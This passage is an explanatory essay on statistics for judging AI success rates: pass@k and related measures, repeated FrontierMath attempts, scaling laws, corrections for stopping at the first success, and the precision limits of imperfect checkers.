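Three other measures are easy to confuse with pass@k. Best-of-k is the chance that the attempt picked for submission is correct. Majority voting submits the most common answer among the k attempts. The strictest measure requires all k attempts to succeed. The table shows how much the measures differ for five attempts at one problem, assuming for the majority vote that all wrong answers are the same.

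| Measure | Question it answers | If each attempt succeeds 60% of the time | If each attempt succeeds 40% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| pass@5 | Can the system find a solution within five attempts? | 99% | 92% |
| Best-of-5 | Will the submitted attempt be correct? | 60% with a random pick, 99% with a perfect checker | 40% with a random pick, 92% with a perfect checker |
| Majority vote | Can agreement stand in for a checker? | 68% | 32% |
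| All five succeed | Can a user rely on the system every time? | 8% | 1% |

Voting selects the most common answer, so it helps in one column and hurts in the other. If the wrong answers differ from one another, a correct answer can win with much less than half the votes. Voting works for numbers and other short answers, but not for research proofs, because two correct proofs of the same theorem rarely match.

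For research results, the choice is usually between pass@k and best-of-k, and it depends on the checker. Pass@k counts a problem as solved if any of the attempts is correct, even if nobody could tell which one. Chen and colleagues describe this as letting an "oracle" that knows the tests pick the best attempt. They tested a version of their code-writing model Codex on 164 programming problems. With one attempt per problem, it solved 37.7%. With 100 attempts, at least one passed the tests for 77.5% of the problems. When they submitted only the attempt with the highest average probability per token according to the model, 44.5% were solved. Selecting by the model's own probabilities therefore achieved about a sixth of the gain possible with a perfect checker.

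When Lean checks the attempts, users get the full pass@k success rate because they can run the same checker and discard the failures. Without a checker, a user with one correct proof among 100 attempts must rule out 99 wrong ones, and a random pick has a 1% chance of being right. *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (2025) models two separate steps: producing at least one correct answer, then getting a scoring model to rank a correct answer first. A report that quotes pass@k for work that only human referees can judge should also give the number of attempts the referees had to read.

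Pass@k can mislead even with a perfect answer key if the answers are easy to guess. On a multiple-choice question with four options, random guessing has a pass@10 of 94%.

### Why an average success rate does not determine pass@k

Suppose a system has a pass@1 of 10% on a pool of 100 problems. If it has a 10% chance on every problem, pass@10 is 1−0.9^10, or 65%. If it always solves ten of the problems and never solves the other 90, pass@10 is still 10%. Any other mix of chances with the same average gives a pass@10 between these two values. For example, if the system has a 20% chance on half of the problems and none on the rest, pass@10 is 45%.

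To tell these cases apart, we need at least two attempts at each problem. If every problem has a 10% chance of being solved on each attempt, we should expect to solve about 18 problems once and one twice. If ten problems are always solved and the rest never are, we will solve those ten twice and none once. This is why researchers calculate pass@k for each problem before averaging. Readers can't do this if a report gives only the total number of successes and attempts.

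*GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's September 2026 announcement of that model, reports results on SRE-Bench, a test of working out what a program does without its source code. The older GPT-5.6 Sol solved 55.9% of the tasks in one attempt and 68.7% within four. With a 55.9% chance on every task, it would have solved about 96% within four independent attempts. It therefore had little or no chance of solving most of the tasks it failed on the first attempt. GPT-6 Astra solved 88.0% in one attempt and 99.2% within four, so it did better with one attempt than Sol did with four.

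The ranking of two systems can also depend on k. Suppose one system always solves 40% of the problems and never solves the rest, while another has a 20% chance of solving any problem on each attempt. At k = 1, the first scores 40% and the second 20%, but at k = 10 the first still scores 40% and the second scores 89%. As k grows, the score depends less on how readily a system solves problems and more on how many it can solve at all. *Towards Understanding On-Policy Distillation through the Lens of Test-Time Scaling* (2026) analyzes how training one model on feedback from another can improve results at small k but lose the advantage at large k. A developer that chooses k after seeing the results can choose a value that favors its own system.

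### GPT-5's 32 runs on FrontierMath

*Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models*, published by the research organization Epoch AI in October 2025, describes an unusually detailed test of what repeated attempts can achieve. FrontierMath is Epoch AI's benchmark of hundreds of original problems by expert mathematicians. Software can check the answers, which are typically large integers or complicated expressions, so lucky guesses are rare. OpenAI's GPT-5 attempted each of 290 problems 32 times.

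| Attempts per problem | Solved at least once | Share of 290 | Gain from doubling, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85 | 29% | – |
| 2 | 101 | 35% | 5.4 |
| 4 | 114 | 39% | 4.5 |
| 8 | 123 | 43% | 3.3 |
| 16 | 130 | 45% | 2.1 |
| 32 | 134 | 46% | 1.5 |

If each attempt had had a 29% chance of success on every problem, GPT-5 would have solved practically all of them within 32 attempts. Each doubling of k, the number of attempts, added about one point less to pass@k than the doubling before. Epoch AI extended this pattern and estimated that GPT-5 would level off below 50%. Earlier work had suggested instead that pass@k grows in proportion to the logarithm of k, so that each doubling would add the same number of points.

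To test this, Epoch AI picked ten of the unsolved problems at random and had GPT-5 attempt each another 100 times. All 1,000 attempts failed, so it is unlikely that many of the unsolved problems are just out of reach. The result can't show that any of the ten is impossible, because 100 failures on a problem rule out only success rates above about 3%, at 95% confidence. Epoch AI gives the example of a solution that takes ten steps, each with a 50% chance of success. A model would solve the problem about once in a thousand attempts, and would need 709 attempts for an even chance of solving it.

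Other models only slightly increased the number of problems solved. Across all 127 runs it had collected, Epoch found that 165 problems, or 57%, had been solved at least once. Epoch sorted the runs into six groups, and 140 of the 165 problems were solved in at least two of them. The 32 GPT-5 runs solved only one problem that no other run had solved. ChatGPT Agent solved 14 such problems, probably because it could search the web. Epoch guessed that rerunning all these models many times would still leave the total below 70%. The 57% is not the pass@k of any system a user could run, because it combines different models, harnesses and budgets.

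The caps were estimates for the models of 2025, and errors in the benchmark probably made them too low. Epoch had assumed that at most 10% of the problems were faulty. Of the 300 problems in this part of the benchmark, including the public ones, it corrected 123 and removed five in June 2026, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*. Some of the corrections may not have affected whether a model could score, but more attempts won't help a model on a problem whose answer key is wrong. Any repeated-attempts curve may therefore flatten out partly because of errors in the checker, as well as the limits of the system.

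Newer models soon needed far fewer attempts. GPT-5.4 Pro solved 50% of the same problems in a single run, according to Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*. GPT-5 had solved fewer in 32 runs. Progress was even faster on Tier 4, a smaller set of harder problems. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that GPT-5 Pro solved six of 48 problems in each of two runs, and eight different problems across both. GPT-5.2 Pro then solved 15 in one run, including 11 that at least one model had solved before, according to Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4*. By September 2026, GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6% on the corrected version of Tier 4, according to OpenAI. In *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4*, written for the Chinese outlet QbitAI, henry (2026) reported that it also solved the last problem no model had solved, which meant that AI had solved every Tier 4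 problem at least once.

These scores can rise because a new model solves more reliably what earlier models solved occasionally, or because it solves problems that no model had solved before. Epoch AI argued in 2025 that only the second would be a meaningful advance in capability, and the Tier 4 results include both. But the success rate still depends on which problems are tested. In the same month, GPT-6 Astra resolved only two of the 68 open conjectures in Adamczewski and Bloom's benchmark.

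### Power laws and the limits of extrapolation

Researchers would like to predict pass@1000 without running 1,000 attempts. In 2024 Brown and colleagues published up to 10,000 attempts per problem by several language models. They found that the success rate over a whole pool of problems often follows a power law, meaning that the negative logarithm of pass@k shrinks by a constant factor each time k doubles. When pass@k is close to 100%, the share of unsolved problems shrinks by nearly the same factor.

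This was puzzling, because the chance that all attempts fail on any single problem falls exponentially, which is much faster. The slower decline occurs because problems vary in difficulty. After k attempts, the problems that remain unsolved are mostly those with a success rate below about 1/k, so the curve depends on how many problems have success rates close to zero. If success rates are spread evenly between 0 and 100%, the share unsolved after k attempts is 1/(k+1), which is 10% after nine attempts and 1% after 99. A single problem with a 50% success rate would have only a 0.2% chance of remaining unsolved after nine attempts.

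*A Simple Model of Inference Scaling Laws* (2024) reproduced the curves of Brown and colleagues by assuming that difficulty follows a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves for quantities between 0 and 1. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) then proved that a power law with exponent b appears if and only if the density of problems with success rate p behaves like p^(b−1) near zero. The evenly spread pool is the case b = 1. With b = 0.5, there are many more nearly impossible problems, and halving the share unsolved takes four times as many attempts.

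*Don't Let Gains FADE* (2026) shows that if nearly impossible problems are rare enough, the share unsolved falls faster than any power law as attempts increase. If some problems are strictly impossible for the system, the curve levels off, as GPT-5's seemed to do. *Learning Shrinks the Hard Tail* (2026) uses a simplified mathematical model to study how training reduces the number of very hard cases, which changes how quickly the success rate rises with further attempts. A curve measured on one version of an AI model may therefore not hold for the next. *More Bang for the Buck* (2026) converts pass@k into the number of problems solved for a given cost, which is more useful to someone with a fixed budget.

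All of these laws depend on the problems that are rarely or never solved, and a small experiment provides the least information about those. A problem with a success rate of one in a thousand has only a 1.6% chance of being solved in 16 attempts, so it looks almost exactly like an impossible one. With 1,000 attempts, the chance rises to 63%. Singh and Singh (2026) prove in *What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify* that n attempts per problem generally determine pass@k only up to k = n. Beyond that, pools with different mixtures of difficulty can produce exactly the same results, and adding more problems doesn't help. For example, in the pool of 100 problems with a pass@1 of 10%, one attempt per problem can't distinguish a pass@10 of 65% from one of 10%.

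They measured the resulting uncertainty using Brown and colleagues' data from Llama 3 models. With only the information that would be available from 16 attempts per problem, they calculated the lowest and highest possible failure rates after 1,000 attempts. The highest was more than 2,600 times the lowest on one set of math problems, but the ratio could be as small as 1.5 on a set of programming problems.

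Increasing the number of attempts per problem from 16 to 64 reduced the uncertainty on the math problems to about 3%. Only more attempts at each problem could have this effect.

Forecasts that assume a particular distribution of difficulty can be far off. On a set of grade-school math problems, Singh and Singh found that a forecast based on the Beta distribution understated the remaining failures by a factor of at least 85. Nearly all of those failures came from a single problem, which the model had solved 13 times in 10,000 attempts. They ask researchers to publish such forecasts next to the full range that the data allow.

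Their simplest bound also applies to GPT-5's results on FrontierMath. If a share q of the problems remains unsolved after n attempts, the expected share unsolved after k attempts lies between q^(k/n) and q. GPT-5 left 54% unsolved after 32 attempts, so ignoring sampling error, it would leave between 29% and 54% unsolved after 64. The bound therefore puts pass@64 between 46% and 71%. The full success counts would narrow this range, but Epoch's cap of 50% still depends on the gains continuing to shrink at the same pace.

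*Hinted Scaling Laws* (November 2026) uses repeated attempts to predict how larger models will perform. It treats each doubling of the number of attempts, k, as one more unit of help to the model, much as 1,024 attempts are equivalent to ten bits of hints by Gowers's reasoning. Fitting model size and k together generally improved the forecasts over a baseline, though the paper's main method, which combines several kinds of hints, did better.

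### What to report

To make a success rate usable, a report should state the k in pass@k, the number of attempts at each problem (n), the budget of each attempt, and the cost per success, including the cost of failed attempts. If it also gives the number of successes on each problem, readers can calculate pass@k for every k up to n. This calculation assumes the team fixed n in advance, and needs a correction if the team stopped at the first success.

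The budget can matter as much as the number of attempts. GPT-5 scored 25% on FrontierMath under Epoch AI's usual token limit and 29% with ten times the limit, a gain almost as large as that from a second attempt. Epoch AI also found that GPT-5.4 at a high reasoning setting solved 38% of Tier 4 problems in ten attempts, the same share that the Pro version solved in one. Reporting these results with the number of attempts but not the budgets would be misleading.

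Reports should also state the other settings used. For one of their models, Chen and colleagues got the best pass@1 at a temperature of 0.2 and the best pass@100 at 0.8, because more varied attempts are more likely to include a correct one. Quoting both figures together would present two configurations as one. OpenAI notes that its published benchmark scores are the maximum at any effort setting. Choosing the highest of several scores also introduces a selection effect, although a small one when the scores are close.

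The number of attempts per solved problem usually rises as attempts accumulate, because the easy problems get solved first. In GPT-5's first run on FrontierMath, 290 attempts solved 85 problems, or 3.4 attempts per solved problem. Over all 32 runs, the average was 69. The last 16 runs solved only four new problems, at 1,160 attempts each. If those runs had retried only the unsolved problems, each new solution would still have taken about 640 attempts.

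A complete account can be short. Suppose a team makes 20 attempts at each of 50 problems, with a limit of $30 per attempt, and spends $24,000 in total because some attempts end before reaching the limit. Sixty attempts succeed, solving eight of the problems. The success rate is 6% per attempt, and 16% of the problems are solved within 20 attempts. The average cost is $400 per successful attempt and $3,000 per solved problem. The cost per solved problem is the one to compare with the cost of solving a new problem some other way.

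## Correcting for stopping at the first success

People often retry until something works and then report it, instead of fixing the number of attempts in advance. Statisticians call this optional stopping, which means deciding when to stop based on the results so far. It makes the success rate look higher than it is, but a team that has recorded all its attempts can correct for it.

Announcements often leave open whether this happened. Epoch AI's *First AI solution on FrontierMath* congratulates two users, Kevin Barreto and Liam Price, who "first elicited" a solution to an open problem from GPT-5.4 Pro. The problem was a conjecture that the mathematicians Will Brian and Paul Larson published in 2019 but could not prove. "Elicited" could describe a success on the first prompt or on the fiftieth. Epoch AI had earlier tested the same model on its collection of open problems and got no solutions.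 If the conjecture was already in the collection, at least one attempt had failed.

### Why one success in N attempts overstates the rate

Suppose the first success comes on attempt N. The obvious estimate of the success rate per attempt is 1/N. If attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability p, the first success comes on attempt n with probability p(1−p)^(n−1), because n−1 failures have to come first. Weighting each possible value of 1/n by this probability and adding them up gives

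average of 1/N = −p·ln(p) / (1−p)

where ln is the natural logarithm. The result is always higher than p.

| True success rate per attempt | Average of 1/N | Overstated by a factor of |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 69.3% | 1.4 |
| 10% | 25.6% | 2.6 |
| 1% | 4.7% | 4.7 |
| 0.1% | 0.69% | 6.9 |

The excess comes from lucky early successes. A system with a true success rate of 1% has a 1% chance of succeeding on its first attempt, and the estimate is then 100%. This case adds one percentage point to the average estimate. Fewer than one series in ten ends within ten attempts, but those series contribute 2.9 of the average's 4.7 percentage points. Unlucky series can't offset them because an estimate can't fall below zero.

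Most single series are less misleading than the average suggests. At a true rate of 1%, about half of them end by attempt 69, where the estimate is 1.4%. The bias does the most harm when someone averages 1/N over many problems or teams. It is better to divide total successes by total attempts. A hundred series at a 1% rate produce 100 successes in about 10,000 attempts, which gives an estimate of about 1%.

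The bias also disappears if we estimate how many attempts a success takes instead of how often attempts succeed. Lengyel's *Note on the Unbiased Estimation of a Function of the Parameter* shows that N is an unbiased estimate of 1/p. A team that succeeds on attempt 50 can therefore use 50 as a rough estimate of the attempts needed per success and calculate the cost from that, but it shouldn't convert the figure into a success rate of 2%.

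### Haldane's correction

In 1945 the biologist J. B. S. Haldane studied how to estimate the frequency of a rare trait. The method is to decide in advance to stop at the r-th success, where r is at least two, and to estimate the rate as

(r−1) / (N−1)

where N is now the total number of attempts. If the third success comes on attempt 41, the estimate is 2/40, or 5%, instead of 3/41, or 7.3%.

The formula leaves out the last attempt, which had to be a success because of the stopping rule. Leaving it out removes the bias exactly. The first attempt succeeds with probability p. If a series took N attempts, the other r−1 successes are equally likely to fall anywhere among the first N−1 attempts, so the chance that the first attempt succeeded is (r−1)/(N−1). Averaged over all possible series, this chance must equal p.

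The argument fails when there is only one success. The only unbiased estimate is then the result of the first attempt, 100% if it succeeded (N = 1) and 0% if it failed, as Lengyel notes. This is right on average but useless, since it gives a rate of zero to a system that has just succeeded on attempt 50. A team with one success can continue until it gets a second. If the first came on attempt 8 and the second on attempt 61, the estimate falls from 1/8, or 12.5%, to 1/60, or 1.7%. The team should continue regardless of when the first success came, because choosing which series to extend would introduce a new bias.

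Waiting for a second success removes the bias, but the estimate is still very rough. Mendo and Hernando (2008), in *Estimation of a probability with optimum guaranteed confidence in inverse binomial sampling*, calculate how many successes a given precision requires. A team has to wait for 17 successes to estimate the true rate within a factor of 1.5 with 90% confidence, whatever that rate is. No estimator based on stopping at a set number of successes can guarantee this with fewer. At a true rate of 1%, 17 successes take 1,700 attempts on average. Those attempts would cost about $1,650 at the $0.97 per conjecture of Jenne and colleagues' first pass, or $510,000 if each used a $300 budget.

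### Eleven attempts at one FrontierMath problem

In March 2026 GPT-5.4 solved a Tier 4 problem that the Polish mathematician Bartosz Naskręcki had written for FrontierMath. NDTV reported that it had succeeded once in 11 attempts. Naskręcki's *Performance Analysis of Repeated LLM Attempts at a Research-Level Mathematics Problem* labels the attempts Iteration 1 to 10 and "Final", and only "Final" reached the right answer. The series seems to have ended at its first success, in which case 1/11, or 9.1%, would be a biased estimate of GPT-5.4's success rate per attempt on this problem.

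The attempts seem to have been independent. They ran under identical conditions, and each started with no memory of the others. Three of the failed attempts guessed answers 6.4% to 6.8% too high, but this doesn't show that one attempt influenced another, because independent attempts by the same model can share its weaknesses.

However, Epoch AI had run GPT-5.4 "an additional ten times" on all of Tier 4 to calculate a pass@10 score, and one of those runs solved Naskręcki's problem. The eleven attempts are presumably these ten and one earlier run. Epoch AI therefore chose the number without regard to this problem, and "Final" may not have been the last run. The estimate of 9.1% needs no correction for optional stopping.

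The margin of error also depends on whether the number of attempts was fixed in advance or the series ended at the first success. An exact 95% interval excludes any success rate at which a result at least as high as the observed one, or at least as low, would have a probability below 2.5%. For one success in a fixed eleven attempts, the interval runs from 0.2% to 41%. If success had ended the series, it would run from 0.2% to 31%. The upper limit is lower in the second case because stopping at the first success on attempt 11 requires ten failures in a row, which is very unlikely at a high success rate. At a rate of 35%, the chance of ten straight failures is 1.3%, so the second interval excludes that rate. The first interval includes it because the chance of at most one success in eleven attempts, in any position, is 6.1%.

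Either way, the interval includes success rates as low as one in 400 attempts and as high as one in three or four. The ten failed attempts offer a little evidence that the rate is toward the lower end. Naskręcki, working with Claude Code, scored each attempt on the seven steps of the official solution. The failures averaged 2.2 steps, the best of them scored 4.5, and none fully found the seventh step. A model close to solving the problem regularly would probably have come nearer more often.

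### Testing again after every batch

Optional stopping can also make two equally good systems look different. Suppose a team compares a new harness with its old one by calculating a p-value, the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the harnesses were equally good. By convention, a p-value below 5% counts as significant, so a team that tests once has a 5% chance of a false positive when the harnesses are equally good. If the team tests after every batch of attempts and stops as soon as the p-value falls below 5%, each test adds another chance of a false positive.

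In 1969 Armitage, McPherson and Rowe calculated how quickly these chances add up for several types of data. *Size of cancer clinical trials and stopping rules* (Pocock, 1978) gives the figures for comparing two treatments at regular intervals, and the stricter threshold that would bring the overall rate back to 5%.

| Number of tests | Chance of at least one false positive | Threshold needed at each test |
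|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 2 | 8% | 2.9% |
| 5 | 14% | 1.6% |
| 10 | 19% | 1.1% |
| 20 | 25% | 0.75% |
| 100 | 37% | |
| 1,000 | 53% | |

Ten tests on separate data would have a 40% chance of at least one false positive. Here the chance is only 19%, because each test reuses the data from the earlier ones. But it keeps growing with more tests, and a team that never stops testing is certain to find a significant difference eventually, even if no real difference exists.

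A trial design that uses the stricter thresholds is called group sequential. In one of Pocock's examples, doctors compared two drug combinations for lymphoma. At the fifth analysis, tumors had responded in 31 of 59 patients on one combination and 23 of 67 on the other. The p-value was about 4%, which would have been significant in a single test but was above the 1.6% threshold for five analyses. Pocock called the result "interesting but inconclusive".

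This design requires the team to fix the number of tests in advance. Later designs relaxed this requirement, including one that Gordon Lan and David DeMets introduced in 1983 (Gluud and Thorlund, 2025, *Long overdue recognition of Klim McPherson's 1974 article on sequential analysis*). Their method lets researchers use up the 5% gradually, so they can choose when to test along the way.

### Intervals that stay valid whenever one stops

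AI developers often don't know in advance how many attempts they will make or how often they will look at the results, so a confidence sequence suits them better than an ordinary confidence interval. It gives an updated interval after every attempt, with at least a 95% chance that all of these intervals contain the true rate. *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Hsu and Shekhar, 2026) contrasts this with an ordinary interval, whose guarantee holds only at a number of attempts fixed beforehand. A team using a confidence sequence can stop at any point, including at the first success, and the guarantee still holds.

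One way to construct such a sequence is to imagine a gambler who starts with $1 and bets against a particular success rate, at odds that would be fair if that rate were true. If the rate is true, the gambler has at most a 5% chance of reaching $20, however long the game lasts. We can therefore reject any rate against which the gambler reaches $20. The rates that remain form the confidence sequence.

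For example, suppose the gambler bets against a rate of 1% by backing a rate of 10%. A success is ten times as likely at 10% as at 1%, so each success multiplies the money by ten. Each failure multiplies it by 0.90/0.99, a loss of about 9%. After one success the gambler has at most $10, so a single success cannot rule out a rate of 1% with this bet, even if it comes on the first attempt. A second success rules it out if it comes by attempt 18.

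This calculation gives a likelihood ratio, which compares how likely the data are under two rates. *Accumulation Bias in meta-analysis* applies the same threshold to series of medical studies, where researchers may decide whether to run another study after seeing the previous results.

This flexibility makes the interval wider. For one success in eleven attempts, a standard version that weights all possible success rates equally gives 0.04% to 51%. On larger data sets, the method can still settle many comparisons early. *Rank Confidence Sequences* (2026) applies it to rankings of language models. Halfway through MMLU, a large multiple-choice benchmark, it had established half of the 190 pairwise orderings among the twenty best models. However, an evaluator couldn't have picked those twenty in advance, because identifying them took the complete results.

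### The dispute over the stopping rule

Many statisticians think these corrections are unnecessary. Suppose two laboratories each report ten failures and one success, but one had planned eleven attempts and the other stopped at its first success. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the probability of the result is 11p(1−p)^10 for the first laboratory and p(1−p)^10 for the second. These differ only by a constant factor of 11, so both results support any one success rate over another to the same degree.

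According to the likelihood principle, this makes the two results equally good evidence about p. The exact intervals violate the principle because they also depend on results that could have occurred but didn't. *The Bayesian Way* (2025) uses a similar comparison to explain the principle and describes Allan Birnbaum's theorem, which derives it from two other principles of inference.

Bayesian statistics satisfies the likelihood principle automatically. A Bayesian starts with a prior, a distribution of how plausible each success rate seemed beforehand, and multiplies it by the probability of the data at each rate. The factor of 11 cancels when the result is rescaled to total 1.

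| Method | Assumed stopping rule | 95% interval for one success in eleven attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Exact interval | Eleven attempts, fixed in advance | 0.2% to 41% |
| Exact interval | Stop at the first success | 0.2% to 31% |
| Confidence sequence | Any | 0.04% to 51% |
| Bayesian, all rates equally plausible beforehand | Irrelevant | 2% to 38% |

The idea that the stopping rule is irrelevant strikes many people as absurd at first. The Bayesian statistician Jimmie Savage, quoted in *Lectures on Statistics in Theory* (2018), recalled thinking it "patently wrong" when he heard it in 1952, but later he could hardly believe that anyone resisted something "so patently right".

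Frequentists, who judge a method by how often it would lead to errors over many repetitions, reply that the stopping rule affects the error rate. A team that keeps testing until p < 5% will always reach that threshold, so its finding shouldn't count for much. Bayesians can answer that the p-value is the wrong measure. If the team instead waits for a likelihood ratio of 20 against a specific hypothesis that is true, it has at most a 5% chance of ever getting one.

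This defense is weaker when the prior is only a convenient default. In 2014, Jeffrey Rouder simulated experiments that stopped once the odds between two hypotheses reached 10 to 1 or after 25 observations. The final odds were accurate. Among experiments that ended at 3.5 to 1, for example, the favored hypothesis was true about 3.5 times as often as the other. De Heide and Grünwald (2017), in *Why optional stopping is a problem for Bayesians*, reply that the simulated data came from the same prior used in the analysis. Researchers often pick a prior for convenience instead, and the final odds can then be inaccurate.

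This can matter a lot at AI success rates. If a Bayesian considers all rates equally plausible beforehand, the average estimate after s successes in n attempts is (s+1)/(n+2). With a true rate of 1%, this estimate averages 2.0% over series of exactly 100 attempts. Over series that stop at the first success, which also take 100 attempts on average, it averages 6.4%, even worse than the 4.7% from 1/N. A prior that favors low rates would do much better on hard research problems. For the eleven attempts, the choice of prior matters far more than the stopping rule. Someone who began with a prior worth one success in 100 attempts would estimate 1.8%, while someone who considered all rates equally plausible would estimate 15%.

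Evaluators already rely on the Bayesian argument. *Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, 2026) presents software from the UK AI Security Institute that ends a test once its estimates are precise enough. In nine trials, the software would have saved 57% to 97% of the planned attempts and barely changed the scores. In a separate simulation, however, intervals that should have contained the true rate 94% of the time did so only about 80% of the time. Pilditch also warns that a system that rarely succeeds can look like one that never does. The software therefore stops less readily when the estimated success rate is below 1%, where many results on open problems would fall.

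Even Bayesians sometimes need to know the stopping rule. They can ignore it if a team stopped because of the results it reports, or because it ran out of time or money. But if the team stopped because of something else it knew about the system's ability, such as unpublished results on similar problems, the decision to stop is also evidence about that ability. *Statistical reform and the replication crisis* (2018) calls such stopping rules informative.

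Stopping rules can also matter because of incentives. *Differences Among Noninformative Stopping Rules Are Often Relevant to Bayesian Decisions* (2017) defends the likelihood principle but points out that a person's way of making decisions can influence which stopping rules others choose. If investors or journalists reward every success without asking how the search ended, developers have a reason to keep searching until they succeed.

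### Series that nobody reports

Both sides of this dispute assume that the team reports all its data. *Frequentist and Bayesian Confidence Intervals* gives an intuitive reason why stopping rules might not matter. It describes an endless chain of observations that the experimenter cuts into pieces, which add up to the same chain wherever the cuts fall. This argument fails if the experimenter throws some of the pieces away.

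Suppose a laboratory makes up to ten attempts at each of 100 open problems, moving on as soon as it solves one. It publishes only the solved problems, with the true number of attempts at each. The table shows the expected results for two systems, one ten times as good as the other.

| | Success rate of 1% per attempt | Success rate of 0.1% per attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Problems solved | 9.6 | 1.0 |
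| Average attempts per published solution | 5.4 | 5.5 |
| Average of 1/N in the published solutions | 30% | 29% |
| Total attempts, including unsolved problems | 956 | 996 |

The published attempt counts look almost the same for both systems. When successes are rare, a success within the first ten attempts is about equally likely to have come on any of the ten, so we can learn almost nothing about the success rate from N. The systems differ in how many problems they failed to solve, but the laboratory hasn't published that number.

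A Bayesian who knows about the missing series has to calculate the probability of seeing each report given that only successes appear. That probability is nearly the same for every low success rate, so the reports barely change the prior. Haldane's correction doesn't help either, because it applies to a complete series and the failed series are missing. A confidence sequence limits the chance that each series misleads the reader to at most 5%. Among 100 series, up to five would still be misleading on average, and a laboratory that publishes only its most impressive results may be publishing those.

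A laboratory that has kept records can correct for this simply by publishing its total number of attempts, including those at problems it never solved. The first system then has 9.6 successes in 956 attempts, or 1%, and the second has one in 996, or 0.1%.

Naskręcki's problem attracted attention because no model had solved it before, so selection also affects the 9.1% figure. Of the 48 problems in Tier 4, 30 had never been solved when Epoch AI began testing the GPT-5.4 models. If GPT-5.4 made eleven attempts at each of them, it made 330 attempts and solved one problem, a rate of 0.3%. The model may solve Naskręcki's problem 9% of the time and the others never, or it may have a small chance of solving any of them and have solved this one by luck. Epoch AI also published the pass@10 for the whole tier, which lets readers consider both explanations.

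## Judging results picked by an imperfect check or a noisy score

So far we have counted an attempt as a success whenever the checker accepted it. This is safe with Lean, which rejects invalid proofs no matter how many a system submits. Most checkers are less reliable. Test suites miss bugs, and AI judges and human referees miss gaps in arguments. With these checkers, every retry gives a wrong answer another chance to pass, so the number of attempts affects how likely an announced result is to be correct.

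### Why retrying lets wrong answers through

Suppose a system makes 1,000 attempts at a problem and 1% of its answers are correct. A checker accepts every correct answer, but also 5% of the wrong ones. It therefore accepts 10 correct answers and about 50 wrong ones, so its precision, the share of accepted answers that are correct, is only about 17%. Precision is this low, even though the checker accepts few of the wrong answers, because wrong answers outnumber correct ones by 99 to 1.

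More attempts don't improve the precision, because they add correct and wrong answers in the same proportion. They only make it more likely that the checker accepts something. The table shows what happens if the system submits the first answer that passes.

| Attempts allowed | Chance of producing a correct answer (pass@k) | Chance of submitting a correct answer | Chance of submitting a wrong answer |
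|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% | 5% |
| 10 | 10% | 8% | 38% |
| 100 | 63% | 17% | 83% |
| 1,000 | Nearly 100% | 17% | 83% |

*When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) measures a checker's usefulness as its precision minus the system's success rate without checking. In this example the gain is 16 percentage points, and more retries cannot increase it.

If the problems were easier and half of the system's answers were correct, 95% of the answers the same checker accepted would be correct, but this would fall to 2% if the system's success rate were 0.1%. For 90% of accepted answers to be correct at a success rate of 1%, the checker could accept no more than about one in every 900 wrong answers. *NOVA* (2026) applies this reasoning to AI systems that accumulate discoveries. As new valid findings become rarer, even a low rate of false acceptance lets invalid findings outnumber them.

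Correct answers to open research problems are rare. In Google DeepMind's sweep of the Erdős problems, only 30% of the answers that passed the AI checker were technically correct.

### What happens with real checkers

*The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) argues that false acceptances limit what retrying can achieve. The researchers studied short programming problems from two benchmarks, using each benchmark's original tests as the checker and a much longer set of tests to find out which accepted programs really worked. One problem asked for a program that returns only the positive numbers in a list. The original tests accepted a program that also turned decimals into whole numbers, because those tests contained only whole numbers.

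The accepted programs of weaker models were wrong more often than those of stronger models. Some weaker models therefore couldn't match a single attempt by GPT-4o, however many attempts they made. Stroebl and colleagues also looked for the best number of attempts when a correct program earns one point and a wrong one loses several. With a four-point penalty for a wrong program, the best number was five or fewer for all four models compared, even though there was no penalty for the number of attempts. When the penalty for a wrong program was high enough, it was best to make no attempts.

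Retrying can make accepted answers less reliable because problems differ in difficulty. Suppose the system has a 50% success rate on half of the problems and 1% on the other half, with the same checker as before. After one attempt at each problem, 87% of the accepted answers are correct, and most of them are to easy problems. If the system retries every problem until an answer passes, the share that is correct falls to 56%. An answer first accepted on the tenth attempt has an 18% chance of being correct, since nearly all the problems still without an accepted answer by then are hard ones.

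*Mining or Synthesis?* (Rao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) found this pattern in mathematics. A small language model, Qwen3-8B, wrote up to eight solutions to each problem, and a checker accepted any solution whose final answer matched the answer key. Three mathematics PhDs then graded accepted solutions without knowing how many attempts each problem had taken.

| When the first accepted solution appeared | Accepted solutions that were wrong |
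|---|---|
| Within the first 2 attempts | 28% |
| On attempt 3 or 4 | 35% |
| On attempts 5 to 8 | 49% |

Each figure comes from 100 solutions. The difference between 28% and 35% could easily be chance, but the difference between 28% and 49% is unlikely to be. The first group leaves out problems where both of the first two solutions passed, so 28% probably overstates the error rate on easy problems. Two AI judges also found more errors in later successes, but one put the error rate for the last group at only 24% and the other at 13%. Learning that a result came after many failures is therefore a reason to examine it more closely, unless the checker is as strict as Lean.

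Better models reduce the problem only on tasks where they succeed often. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) compared 17 models on one of the programming benchmarks that Stroebl and colleagues used. The original tests accepted 1.5% of the wrong programs by Vicuna-7B, a weak model, but 31% of those by GPT-4o. A stronger model's mistakes are presumably subtler, though it also makes fewer of them. If 90% of its programs are correct and 31% of the wrong ones pass, only 3% of the accepted programs are wrong. But on problems where only 1% of its programs are correct, 97% of the accepted programs would be wrong at the same 31% pass rate.

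### Checking the same answer again

A team can also use extra computing power to recheck accepted answers instead of generating new ones. *Verification and Self-Improvement in Agentic AI* (2026) stresses that the two procedures are different. In our example, if a second check makes its mistakes independently of the first, only 5% of the 50 or so wrong answers will pass again. That leaves two or three wrong answers alongside the 10 correct ones, for a precision of 80%. A third independent check would raise it to 99%.

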